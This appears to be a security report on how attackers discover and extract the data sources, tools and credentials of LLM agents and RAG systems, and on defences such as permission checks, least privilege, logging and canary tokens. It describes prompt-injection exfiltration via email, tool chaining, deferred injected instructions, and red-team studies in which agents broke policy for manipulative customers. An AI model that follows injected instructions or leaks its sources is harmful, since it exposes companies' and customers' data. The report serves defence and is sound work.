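The membership studies have a similar safeguard, because the documents outside the store came from the same public collections as the documents inside it. If the models had been answering from memory, they would have done well on both.

A simpler solution is to test with documents that the model cannot have read. *Highlight & Summarize* (2025), which proposes a safer design for RAG, uses a test set released only in April 2025, partly for this reason. Few of the extraction studies have done the same.

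ToolSiphon recovers only what the agent will tell that user, which may not be secret in a real company. A copy of public help articles, like LinkedIn's, reveals no secrets. The experiments are most relevant to companies that have spent years assembling a collection such as clinical guidelines or research reports. Each answer may be harmless, but the whole collection is worth a great deal, so these companies want to answer questions without giving the collection away.

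Large knowledge bases are harder to copy in full. At one request per record, an attacker could copy a store of 200 records in an afternoon, but a store as large as the one behind McKinsey's Lilli would take at least 100,000 requests and probably far more. That many requests would be expensive and likely to stand out if anyone is monitoring or limiting use. An attacker who knew what to ask about could still copy everything on one client or subject with a few hundred requests.

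The attacker also can't tell what share of the documents they have recovered because, as Coşğun and colleagues point out, an outsider doesn't know how large the store is. Zang and colleagues could calculate their figure of 74.3% only because they had put the 200 records there themselves. The thieves who copied Cloudflare's support cases, by contrast, could count them before copying them.

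## How a list of data sources shows which agent is worth attacking

A list of data sources can help an adversary choose which agent to attack, as well as plan the attack. MITRE says that mapping an agent's knowledge may "pinpoint high-value targets for further exploitation", and that knowing an agent's tools helps adversaries find those with "the greatest value or opportunity for attack". An adversary has to estimate both value and opportunity, because the most valuable agent may be hard to attack and the easiest to attack may have nothing worth taking.

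### From source names to a target

Suppose an adversary learns that an agent can read a "Supplier master file", an "Invoice queue" and "Payment approval rules", and that it can send email. From this list, the adversary can guess that the agent helps an accounts department pay bills. Such an agent probably has access to suppliers' bank details and the names of the people who authorise payments, and the adversary may be able to use the email tool to extract that information. Without opening a file, the adversary has a fairly specific idea of what an attack could yield.

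Any part of this reasoning can be wrong. The supplier file could be a copy that someone abandoned two years ago, or a training file of imaginary companies. If the list came from the agent itself, it may include sources that don't exist, like the files that some custom GPTs made up. Models can invent tools too. *How do you know an LLM actually used its tools* describes a small informal test in which Qwen3 32B had no tools, but reasoned that it had one for stock prices and then gave a price for Apple's shares. An adversary could have mistaken this for a live financial data feed.

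An agent's role is also an imperfect guide to its data. A payroll assistant may be able to read everyone's salary or only the dates of the next few paydays. MITRE describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. That was true of Zenity's customer service agent, whose list of account owners revealed little about the Salesforce records it could also reach. It is less true of Microsoft 365 Copilot or Slack AI, which have the same permissions as their user. An adversary attacking one of those has to choose which user to target, because the same assistant is worth much more in a finance director's account than in a trainee's.

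Tool descriptions are no more dependable. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examined 19,200 tools and found that 2,170 of them (11.3%) had no description at all, and that mismatches between description and code were common among the rest. Tools on the same server often had the same kinds of mismatch, possibly because the same developers had written them from the same templates. One misleading description on a server is therefore a reason to doubt the others.

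Even accurate tool descriptions may not show whether an agent can send data out, because several harmless-looking tools can together do what none can do alone. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) analysed 90,200 tools on 10,121 MCP servers, and one of its demonstrations disclosed a file through a chain of browsing, clicking and uploading. Its automated analysis reported 27,123 problems, and the researchers confirmed 124 of the 150 they checked by hand. MITRE notes that an adversary can also get data out by having an agent edit a document, update a customer record or generate an image, so an agent without an email tool may still be able to send data to an outsider.

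The adversary also needs a way to make the agent act. MITRE's *Activation Triggers* notes that an adversary who knows what activates an agent could try to trigger it from outside. An incoming email is a promising trigger for an outsider, while a button inside the company's accounting software is not.

### Five agents and one attempt

A list with mistakes can still be useful to an adversary if it is better than a guess. The following example shows how much better it can be, using invented numbers and units that represent the data's value to an adversary.

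| Agent | What its sources suggest | Value of data | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening hours and directions | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Product manuals | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | Job advertisements | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 4 | Customer accounts | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 5 | Planned acquisitions | 40 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

We assume for now that every attempt works. An adversary who can attack only one agent, and knows nothing about any of them, has to choose at random and gains an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 10 + 40) ÷ 5 = 11.2 units. With the list, they choose the fifth agent and gain 40, so the list is worth 40 − 11.2 = 28.8 units to them.

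The list is useful even if it is unreliable. If there is a one-in-three chance that the acquisition files don't exist, attacking the fifth agent still yields about 27 units on average, compared with 8.5 for attacking an agent at random.

The list is worth so much because one agent has most of the valuable data. If each agent's data were worth 11.2 units, the list would be worth nothing. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, a paper on the economics of online attacks, argues that attackers who put effort into each victim reach far fewer people than those who attack everyone at once, so they need victims of above-average value. Targeted attacks are profitable only if value is visible and concentrated in a few targets. Companies often concentrate it by giving one agent access to everything, and a list of sources shows attackers where it is.

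The expected gain also depends on the chance of success. Anyone can chat with the first three agents on the firm's website. The fourth reads email from strangers but has some protection, and only a few senior managers can use the fifth. With these chances included, an attacker who picks an agent at random can expect an average of (0.9 + 1.8 + 2.7 + 6 + 4) ÷ 5 = 3.08 units. The best target is the fourth agent, at 6 units, even though the fifth has four times as much to steal.

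An adversary who knew only what each agent's data was worth would still pick the fifth agent and expect 4 units, barely more than from a random choice. They would expect 2 more units if they also knew how easy each agent was to attack, which depends on things like its tools and triggers. An adversary who knew only how easy each agent was to attack would pick one of the first three and expect 1.8 units on average, less than from a random choice. In this example, knowing the value of the data helps more, but the adversary needs both kinds of information to find the best target.

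The firm should strengthen the fourth agent first, because a well-informed adversary would attack that one. Once the chance of a successful attack on it falls below 0.4, the fifth agent becomes the better target, and further work on the fourth won't reduce what the adversary can expect to gain. The firm also has to keep the fifth agent as hard to attack as it is now. If someone connected it to a shared inbox and the chance of success rose from 0.1 to just over 0.15, it would become the best target.

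This calculation assumes that the adversary gets only one attempt. An adversary who can send the same malicious email to all five agents doesn't have to choose, and would expect to gain 15.4 units by attacking them all. The list is most useful when each attempt takes work or might alert the firm. The calculation also assumes that the firm loses what the adversary gains. A clinic's letters to patients might sell for little on a criminal market, but their theft could ruin the clinic. The firm should use the data's value to the adversary to predict which agent they will attack, and its own potential losses to decide how much to spend on protecting that agent.

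### Four kinds of sensitive material

A source's value to an adversary depends on the kind of material it contains. MITRE gives four examples of embedded knowledge, which differ in how much harm an adversary could do by knowing only the source's name.

| Material | Harm from the name alone | Harm from the contents | Use against another system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Reveals an unannounced product or line of research | A competitor copies the work | Source code shows how to attack the software |
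| Customer data | Reveals who is a customer, or what for | Fraud, blackmail, loss of privacy | Personal details help an impostor pass identity checks |
| Internal policies | Reveals that a check or an exception exists | Shows who approves what, and on what proof | An impostor obtains a payment, a password reset or an account |
| Credentials | Reveals which services the company uses | Gives access to them | The adversary logs in directly |

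Most of the harm from exposed intellectual property usually comes from its contents, because they let a competitor skip the original work. Source code can be used in more ways. The criminal group Scattered Spider steals it from the companies it breaks into, along with code-signing certificates, which programmers use to prove that software is theirs. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory jointly issued by agencies in four countries and updated in July 2025, describes the group's methods.

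Very small disclosures of customer data can do harm. If a fertility clinic's agent has a file named after a patient, the file's name reveals something private about that person. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a medical record's ID number could be too much to reveal, because someone might use it to help identify the patient. Personal details are also useful for impersonation. According to the FBI, Scattered Spider supports its fraudulent phone calls with information from social media, commercial databases and earlier leaks.

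The name of a credential file does little harm unless the adversary can open the file, but it shows them where to look. The contents can be worth more to them than everything else the agent holds, because they may give access to systems the agent isn't connected to. That is why the thieves who used Drift's tokens searched the stolen support cases for keys. A company can cancel stolen credentials, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's date of birth or of its research to a competitor.

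### Why internal policies help an impostor

Many agents can't do their jobs without internal policies, though these may look like the least valuable of the four because a refund manual wouldn't sell for much. A support agent needs the refund rules to apply them, so the rules will usually be in its instructions or document store, where an outsider may be able to get at them.

A title such as "Manager override for failed ID checks" reveals that there is a way around the check, and the document's contents show how it works. Suppose a policy lets a supplier change its bank details by email if it quotes a recent invoice number, and lets one person approve any payment under $10,000. An impostor who has read the policy knows to obtain an invoice number and keep the payment below that limit. They can also avoid mentioning facts that would lead to a refusal.

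Criminals already look for this kind of material. *Jingle Thief* (Setty and Roitman, 2025) describes a group in Morocco that steals employees' Microsoft 365 passwords so it can issue itself gift cards. At one global company, the group kept its access for about ten months and took over more than 60 accounts. It searched SharePoint and OneDrive for the steps for issuing gift cards, spreadsheets that tracked the cards, and instructions for using the ticketing system and remote access. It also often set inboxes to forward messages about approvals. The group then tried to issue high-value cards through several of the company's gift card programmes.

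The internal documents also helped the group reach more accounts. Setty and Roitman report that it used a stolen account to send other employees imitations of the company's ticketing notices, with links to a fake login page. They don't describe any use of an AI agent, but an assistant that can search SharePoint would presumably have saved the group time, as one did for Pen Test Partners' testers when they searched for passwords.

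The FBI says Scattered Spider first calls a company's help desk to find out what information it requires to reset a password. The group makes more calls to gather those details about a particular employee, then poses as that employee and asks for the reset. Someone who had already read the help desk's policy could skip the first calls, each of which might make the staff suspicious. The group also searches Slack, Teams and email for discussion of its own break-in, and frequently joins the calls where staff are responding to it, so a company's plan for handling a breach would interest such a group too.

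In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing an agent's policy helps an attacker. They simulated airline customers who wanted something the rules forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. When the customer had an analysis of the policy and planned around it, the agent broke the rules in 70% of attempts. The rate was 55% without the analysis and 42.5% for a customer who used no strategy. The 15-percentage-point increase from the analysis is a rough estimate, because the test used only 20 requests, with four attempts at each, and both the customer and the agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

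Attackers can also succeed without seeing the policy. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six more recent models as a shop's assistant. The simulated customers couldn't see the shop's rules, but they had a plausible story and adapted to the assistant's replies. The assistants' failure rates ranged from 28% of conversations (Claude Opus 4.8) to 48% (Mistral Large 3). When the customer first completed an unrelated, permitted request in the same conversation, the range rose to between 42% and 66%.

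These figures overstate how often the customer got what they wanted, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues also counted a failure when the assistant resisted the forbidden request but didn't complete a permitted alternative. The researchers also wrote the customers' stories and tactics in advance. Customers who had the same goal and facts but no prepared strategy caused failures in only 12% to 29% of conversations. A real outsider would have to invent a convincing story, and an internal policy would probably help them do it. Neither team tested recent models against customers with and without knowledge of the policy, so the size of the advantage today is unknown.

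The advantage probably also depends on the kind of rule. In a separate test, Nakash and colleagues gave a shop's agent a simple rule to verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive. A customer with the policy analysis got GPT-4o to skip the check in only 2.5% of attempts, though a weaker model, Qwen2.5, skipped it in 31.7%. The airline's rules, by contrast, had exceptions, such as for insured tickets, and a customer could falsely claim that one applied. Similarly, reading the policy helps an impostor less if it requires a code from the real customer's phone than if it accepts an invoice number or a date of birth, which the impostor would then know to look for in the company's other data.

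## Which defences work against source discovery

No defence reliably hides an agent's sources from a person who can talk to it, because the agent needs information about those sources to use them. Companies have more success limiting what data that person can extract. The defence with the strongest evidence is checking permissions before any data reach the model. The evidence for other defences is weaker, and several help only after an adversary knows what the sources are. Specialists disagree about whether discovery is worth preventing.

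### The dispute over secrecy

*Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, in the threat list for the OpenClaw agent project, covers an attacker who asks the agent which tools it has. It records no specific defence and rates the remaining risk as low because "tools are generally documented". OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers against relying on the secrecy of system prompts, which often name an agent's tools and sources.

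Keeping the prompt secret is an unreliable defence, partly because a model can repeat it at any time. A builder who relies on secrecy may neglect the access checks that would still work after a leak. If those checks are sound, an outsider who learns a file's name still can't open the file. On a standard product, an attacker can also guess many of the data sources without seeing the prompt.

ATLAS and Zenity, by contrast, treat discovery as the step that makes later theft possible. An attacker without the names that Zenity's researchers obtained would probably need more attempts, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice. Disclosing some names is also harmful in itself. But Zenity helped MITRE write the ATLAS techniques for agents, so their views are not independent.

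The two sides are partly discussing different things. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can look up the tools that come with it, but no manual lists the titles of a company's own documents. OpenClaw's low rating also applies only to tools. The same page rates the extraction of sensitive data from a conversation as medium and suggests that developers consider controls on which tools are visible.

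An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would have two groups of attackers target the same agent, which can access several hundred documents, and give only one group the list of sources. If both groups stole similar amounts in a similar number of attempts, hiding the list would be wasted effort. They should run the test with and without permission checks, because good checks might make the list useless for theft and leave only the harm from what the source names reveal.

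Zang and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing defences against source discovery, and they suggest that hiding the tool list helps modestly. However, the attackers always knew roughly what the target tool was for, and the experiments included no alarm that could interrupt them.

For now, it seems sensible to hide sources where this has little downside, but unwise to rely on it. Instructing the model not to reveal its sources is a weak defence. Tenable's travel agent, for example, listed its tools when the request was reworded. The harness should instead leave out of the prompt any tool or source that the current user isn't entitled to use, because the model can't repeat a name it hasn't received.

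### What ATLAS recommends

The July 2026 release of ATLAS contains 37 mitigations, and MITRE links none of them to Embedded Knowledge. A copy of MITRE's entry from May 2026 showed none either. The related techniques have more:

| ATLAS technique | Mitigations in the July 2026 release |
|---|---|
| Embedded Knowledge | None |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration (the parent technique) | Limit public disclosure of tools, services, configuration and workflows |
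| Tool Definitions, Activation Triggers, Call Chains | Limit public disclosure of each |
| Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Withhold public documentation that identifies data sources |
| Data from AI Services | Logging, segmentation and three kinds of permission control |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | The same five, plus human approval, validation of inputs and outputs, and limits on tool use around untrusted data |

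The gap looks like an oversight, since the parent technique's advice about public disclosure would apply equally well to data sources. But that advice would not have stopped Zenity's researchers, who got the file name from the agent rather than from anything the company had published.

Some of the advice on protecting a model's hidden instructions applies better to source discovery. MITRE recommends restricting access to stored prompts and configuration files, and filtering out responses that reveal tool names. A company could also filter out responses that name internal files, but an agent that cites its sources has to reveal some names.

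MITRE's entries describe how each mitigation could help but don't give success rates, so the case for each defence has to rest on incidents, experiments and an understanding of how the defence works.

### Checking permissions for each document

In a RAG system with permission checks, the index records who is allowed to read each passage. When someone asks a question, the search software excludes every passage that person isn't allowed to read, then chooses the best matches from the rest. The model never receives the excluded passages, so nothing the person types can make it reveal them.

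MITRE gives separate advice for three situations:

- An agent that acts for one user should have no permission that the user lacks.
- An agent that serves many people needs rules based on their roles or on attributes such as department and country.
- A tool that several agents share should apply the restrictions of whichever agent is calling it.

Builders can easily miss the last of these, as with the MCP servers that used one stored database credential for every caller.

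The best evidence comes from Zang and colleagues, whose attack recovered none of the records above the attacker's membership tier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?*, IBM's 2025 report found that 13% of organisations had suffered AI-related breaches, and that 97% of the breached organisations lacked proper AI access controls. The 97% figure is more widely quoted but less useful, because it can't show how much the controls help without the same figure for organisations that had no breach. If 95% of those also lacked controls, the 97% would be very weak evidence that controls prevent breaches.

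The check has to cover titles and refusals as well as contents. Suppose a trainee asks the imaginary personnel agent about job cuts, and it replies that the trainee doesn't have permission to open "Redundancies 2027". That reply protects the file's contents but reveals that job cuts are planned. It would be safer for the agent to reply as it does when no such document exists, though an employee who should have access would then not know to ask for it.

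Permission checks don't protect files that the company has shared too widely. They also fail when an attacker's instructions run with a victim's permissions, as in the attacks on Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot. If the index copies permissions from the original files only once a night, an employee who leaves a project in the morning can still search its files for the rest of the day.

An agent that answers email from the public often can't be sure who is writing. Unless the company verifies the sender separately, the agent should have only the access the company would give a stranger.

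### Giving an agent fewer sources

An agent can't reveal or leak a source it isn't connected to. If Zenity's replica had lacked the Salesforce tool, the same emails would have yielded a staff list of about ten rows and no customer records. MITRE recommends least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

Splitting one agent into several is a common way to limit what an attacker can reach, but it doesn't always help. Suppose a company has 900 documents, with 300 each on refunds, deliveries and contracts. An attacker who takes control of a single agent handling all three subjects can reach all 900. With three separate agents, the attacker reaches only 300 at a time, but if the same malicious email works on each agent, three emails can get everything. The split is most useful when it keeps the contracts on an agent that outsiders can't contact.

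Builders can also limit what an agent can read within a source. A refunds agent may need the date and price of an order but not the customer's home address. Builders should test these limits, since Tenable's own builders misjudged a tool that fetched one reservation at a time. Access to earlier conversations needs limits too. OpenClaw keeps each sender's session separate so that one person can't find out what another discussed.

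An agent with access to fewer sources can answer fewer questions. If it becomes too limited, employees may connect their own assistants to the same documents, and the company will have less control than before. Removing agents that nobody uses is easier. MITRE advises companies to decommission an agent once they no longer need it, because an abandoned agent may keep its access long after its owner has stopped checking what it does.

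### Limiting who can set the agent to work

The harness can discard messages from addresses that aren't on an approved list before the model reads them. Zenity recommends this restriction, which is better suited to agents that serve employees than to agents that serve the public.

Even where a company can restrict who triggers an agent, an approved person may run it on text that a stranger wrote, as in the PipeLeak attack on Salesforce's agents. Researchers studied a similar risk in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub (ATLAS case AML.CS0067). According to MITRE, issues, pull requests and comments could trigger it, and it then loaded their text into the model's prompt. On a public repository, people outside the project can often write all three.

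MITRE ATLAS recommends limiting which tools an agent can use once it has read untrusted text. A support agent might still draft a reply to a stranger's email, but need an employee's approval to search customer records or send anything. ATLAS also describes how an attacker can get around this by instructing the agent, in the untrusted text, to wait for a later message, by which time the restriction may have ended. The restriction should therefore last as long as the untrusted text, or anything the agent has saved from it, can still influence the model.

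### Removing credentials before indexing

Scanning software can look for credentials in documents before a company makes them searchable. It recognises the standard formats of some keys and can flag long strings that look random. The scan should run before the system splits documents into chunks, because the scanner could miss a key that is split across two chunks.

Red Canary, a security company, recommends automated scans for AI platform keys in code repositories, log files and container images. Cloudflare found its own API tokens in the stolen support cases, which suggests that scanning also works on ordinary business text. If Cloudflare had searched the cases before the theft, it would presumably have found many of these tokens and could have cancelled them.

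Cancelling an exposed credential is as important as deleting it, because someone may already have copied it.

Scanners are more likely to miss passwords that people make up. For example, a note that the server password is the office dog's name followed by the year contains nothing that looks like a key. The scan also misses documents that an agent reads directly through a tool. A second filter can check what the tool returns, and MITRE includes such filters in its advice on guardrails, but they also tend to miss passwords described in ordinary words.

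Permission checks limit the damage from passwords that the scanner misses. These checks are the controls ATLAS recommends against harvesting credentials from a RAG database.

### Keeping keys in a secret manager

With a secret manager, the agent's configuration contains a reference to each key, not the key itself. This protects the data behind a source but does not hide that the source exists. If O'Reilly had opened an OpenClaw control panel set up this way, he would still have seen in the configuration file that the agent used Slack, but he would not have obtained the Slack credential.

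Thieves look for keys in agents' settings. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes the credentials around companies' AI services as a target for harvesting, and cites the Drift theft. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), hrbrmstr, a security researcher, reports on an automated search of decoy servers from late August to early September. The program looked for files that commonly hold cloud credentials and for the settings files of AI coding tools, including one that lists a tool's MCP connections.

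Red Canary recommends short-lived credentials that allow only specific actions. A short lifetime helps if the thief waits, but the thief in hrbrmstr's account tried stolen credentials within ten seconds, so credentials that expired after an hour would still have worked. Limiting what credentials can do is more useful against someone that fast, because a thief gains little from credentials that can only read delivery dates.

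The environment an agent runs in can undo much of this protection. In the Claude Code Action case, the agent's file-reading tool returned the environment variables of the program it was running in, including an Anthropic API key. A key would be just as exposed if a secret manager placed it in those variables when the agent started. A separate program that holds the key and makes approved requests for the agent is safer. An intruder who controls the agent could still misuse that program, but could not take the key and use it elsewhere.

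### Separating private data from outgoing messages

A company could divide the work of an agent like Zenity's replica between two agents. The first would read the customer's email and fill in a form with an order number and a type of request. The second would look up the order but could not contact anyone outside the company. Ordinary software would then send a standard reply containing only the delivery date.

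An attacker could still put instructions in the email, but the form has no field that would carry them to the second agent. This depends on strict checks, because a free-text box for "other details" could hold the attacker's instructions. MITRE recommends running such checks outside the agent. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the agent could tell it to skip them.

This design has a good rationale, but closing every route is hard. Published attacks have got data out through email, images and support tickets. MITRE's segmentation advice includes isolating agents in containers and limiting their network access, which would close some of these routes.

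Separation also makes an agent less flexible. The delivery reply works for a common question but not for a customer with an unusual complaint. The company could send those cases to an employee, who would read the proposed reply before it is sent. That protects the data only if the employee has time to read it properly.

None of this helps if the attacker is the person the agent is supposed to answer. ToolSiphon did not need a hidden channel because the agent returned the records in its ordinary replies.

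### Logs and rate limits

MITRE advises logging an agent's intermediate steps, data access and tool use as well as its inputs and outputs. These details matter because the conversation alone may look harmless. For example, a customer might ask a vague question and receive a polite answer, while the tool log records that the agent opened 40 other customers' files to write it.

Discovery is harder to spot than theft because many honest users also ask an agent what it can do. Enterprise Security Tech describes a campaign in which two internet addresses contacted more than 70 language model endpoints and generated over 80,000 sessions in eleven days. That averages about 100 sessions a day per endpoint, which might not stand out on a busy service. The requests were greetings, simple trivia questions and empty prompts, meant to identify the models and learn how their operators had set them up.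 The campaign did not aim to list data sources, but the same approach could help someone find agents worth questioning.

A more useful alert would trigger when a message to an outside address includes the name of an internal file, and someone should then check the message. Logs also need protection, because they identify the agent's sources.

Rate limits make slow attacks slower. MITRE recommends limits for each user, key or device, with both short-term and longer-term quotas. Suppose a company allows each account 20 questions a day:

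| Attack | Requests needed | Time with one account | Time with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the names of sources and tools | A few | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| Testing whether one document is in the store | 5 | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| ToolSiphon's attack on 200 records | 200 | 10 days | 1 day |

MITRE warns that request limits may not stop attacks that need few requests, and that attackers may spread their requests across accounts. The limits are therefore nearly useless against discovery, but they could still help protect a large collection, which takes many thousands of requests to copy.

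Limiting the number of records returned, as well as the number of questions, may work better. Zenity obtained dozens of customer records with one email, so a cap on daily messages would hardly have mattered. Returning only one record per message would have made the theft much slower.

### Planting false credentials

A company can put a fake key, known as a canary token, in a document and raise an alarm if anyone tries to use it. The key gives access to nothing valuable, and honest users have no reason to try it, so an alarm is a strong sign that someone has read the document and is looking for a way into other systems.

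The largest recent test, by the security company Dragos, examined companies that run AI models for others. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), Moore reports that Dragos put canary tokens in two million prompts and found three provider breaches, theft of prompts and providers that ignored customers' privacy settings. The team sent the prompts from July to November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*, the false secrets included:

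- access keys for empty accounts on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS;
- passwords for remote logins;
- unique web addresses;
- references to private code repositories.

The team put each secret in only one prompt and sent that prompt to only one provider. Moore also controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use a secret, so each attempt showed which provider had leaked it.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that none of the three breached providers knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them, although the earliest breach dated from mid-July. Some prompts leaked even though Dragos had requested "zero data retention", a setting that tells a provider not to keep prompts. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes an explanation: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". OpenRouter, a service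 that passes requests to many providers, responded by removing three of them. Cornelißen adds that it stopped offering zero data retention on 125 endpoints and notified customers who might have been affected.

Dragos tested AI service providers, not company agents, so its results don't show how often adversaries steal from an agent's sources or how well a planted key would protect them. The study still matters to companies that run agents on an outside provider's models, because the prompts contain tool descriptions and retrieved passages. An intruder at the provider could read both without contacting the agent or getting past the company's permission checks. Sophos has seen criminals claim on underground forums that attacks on other targets may incidentally capture AI prompts and generated data.

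hrbrmstr's decoys show how quickly the alarm can work. The thief took 53 planted AWS credentials in six days, and their use on Amazon's AI service set off alerts. In one case the attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the decoy servers, so a record of visitors alone would not have connected it to the theft. The thief's program also began each run with a request apparently meant to detect decoys, but took the false credentials anyway. A more careful thief might not.

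A company could adapt Dragos's method by planting a different key in each of its agent's sources. If someone used the key planted in the support cases, investigators would know to start there. The company would have to exempt these keys from the software that removes credentials before indexing. It should also expect some false alarms, since an agent trying to fix a technical problem might find a planted key and test it.

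The alarm does not go off if the adversary only lists the sources, or steals customer records and ignores the key. A decoy document that raises an alarm whenever the agent retrieves it could catch them earlier, but a search by meaning might also return the decoy to an honest user. MITRE suggests a use that avoids this problem, in which an authorised test team plants false records and tries to extract them before a real attacker can.

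### Keeping an inventory of agents

All these defences require a company to know which agents it has and what each one can read. The first area of an AI security profile from NIST, the US standards agency, is called "Secure" and covers AI as a target for attackers, according to a summary by Darktrace, another security company. It includes agents, prompts, the document collections used for retrieval and the AI supply chain. A company could hardly protect all of these without first listing them.

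MITRE recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists the components and resources used to build an AI system. That is useful for finding a faulty component, but an agent's owner also needs to know what the finished agent can reach. For the imaginary personnel agent, a short record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | Head of personnel |
| Data sources | Staff records and the leave policy |
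| Who can set it to work | Personnel staff |
| Ways to send data outside | None |
| Credentials | One read-only database key, kept in a secret manager |
| Next review | March 2027, or whenever someone adds a source |

Such a record would save time after a breach at a supplier. When Google warned that thieves had taken more of Drift's tokens than it first thought, each customer had to work out what else it had connected to Drift. A company with an up-to-date record could find those connections quickly and cancel the right credentials.

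An inventory soon goes out of date if employees maintain it by hand. Software can build much of it from agents' configuration files and the list of tokens each service has issued. This method would still miss an assistant an employee has connected to work documents through a personal account, unless the service holding the documents records the connection.

A complete inventory would also be very useful to an attacker, because it shows which agent can read the most valuable data and who can run that agent. The company should restrict access to the inventory and keep it out of any collection that its agents can search.
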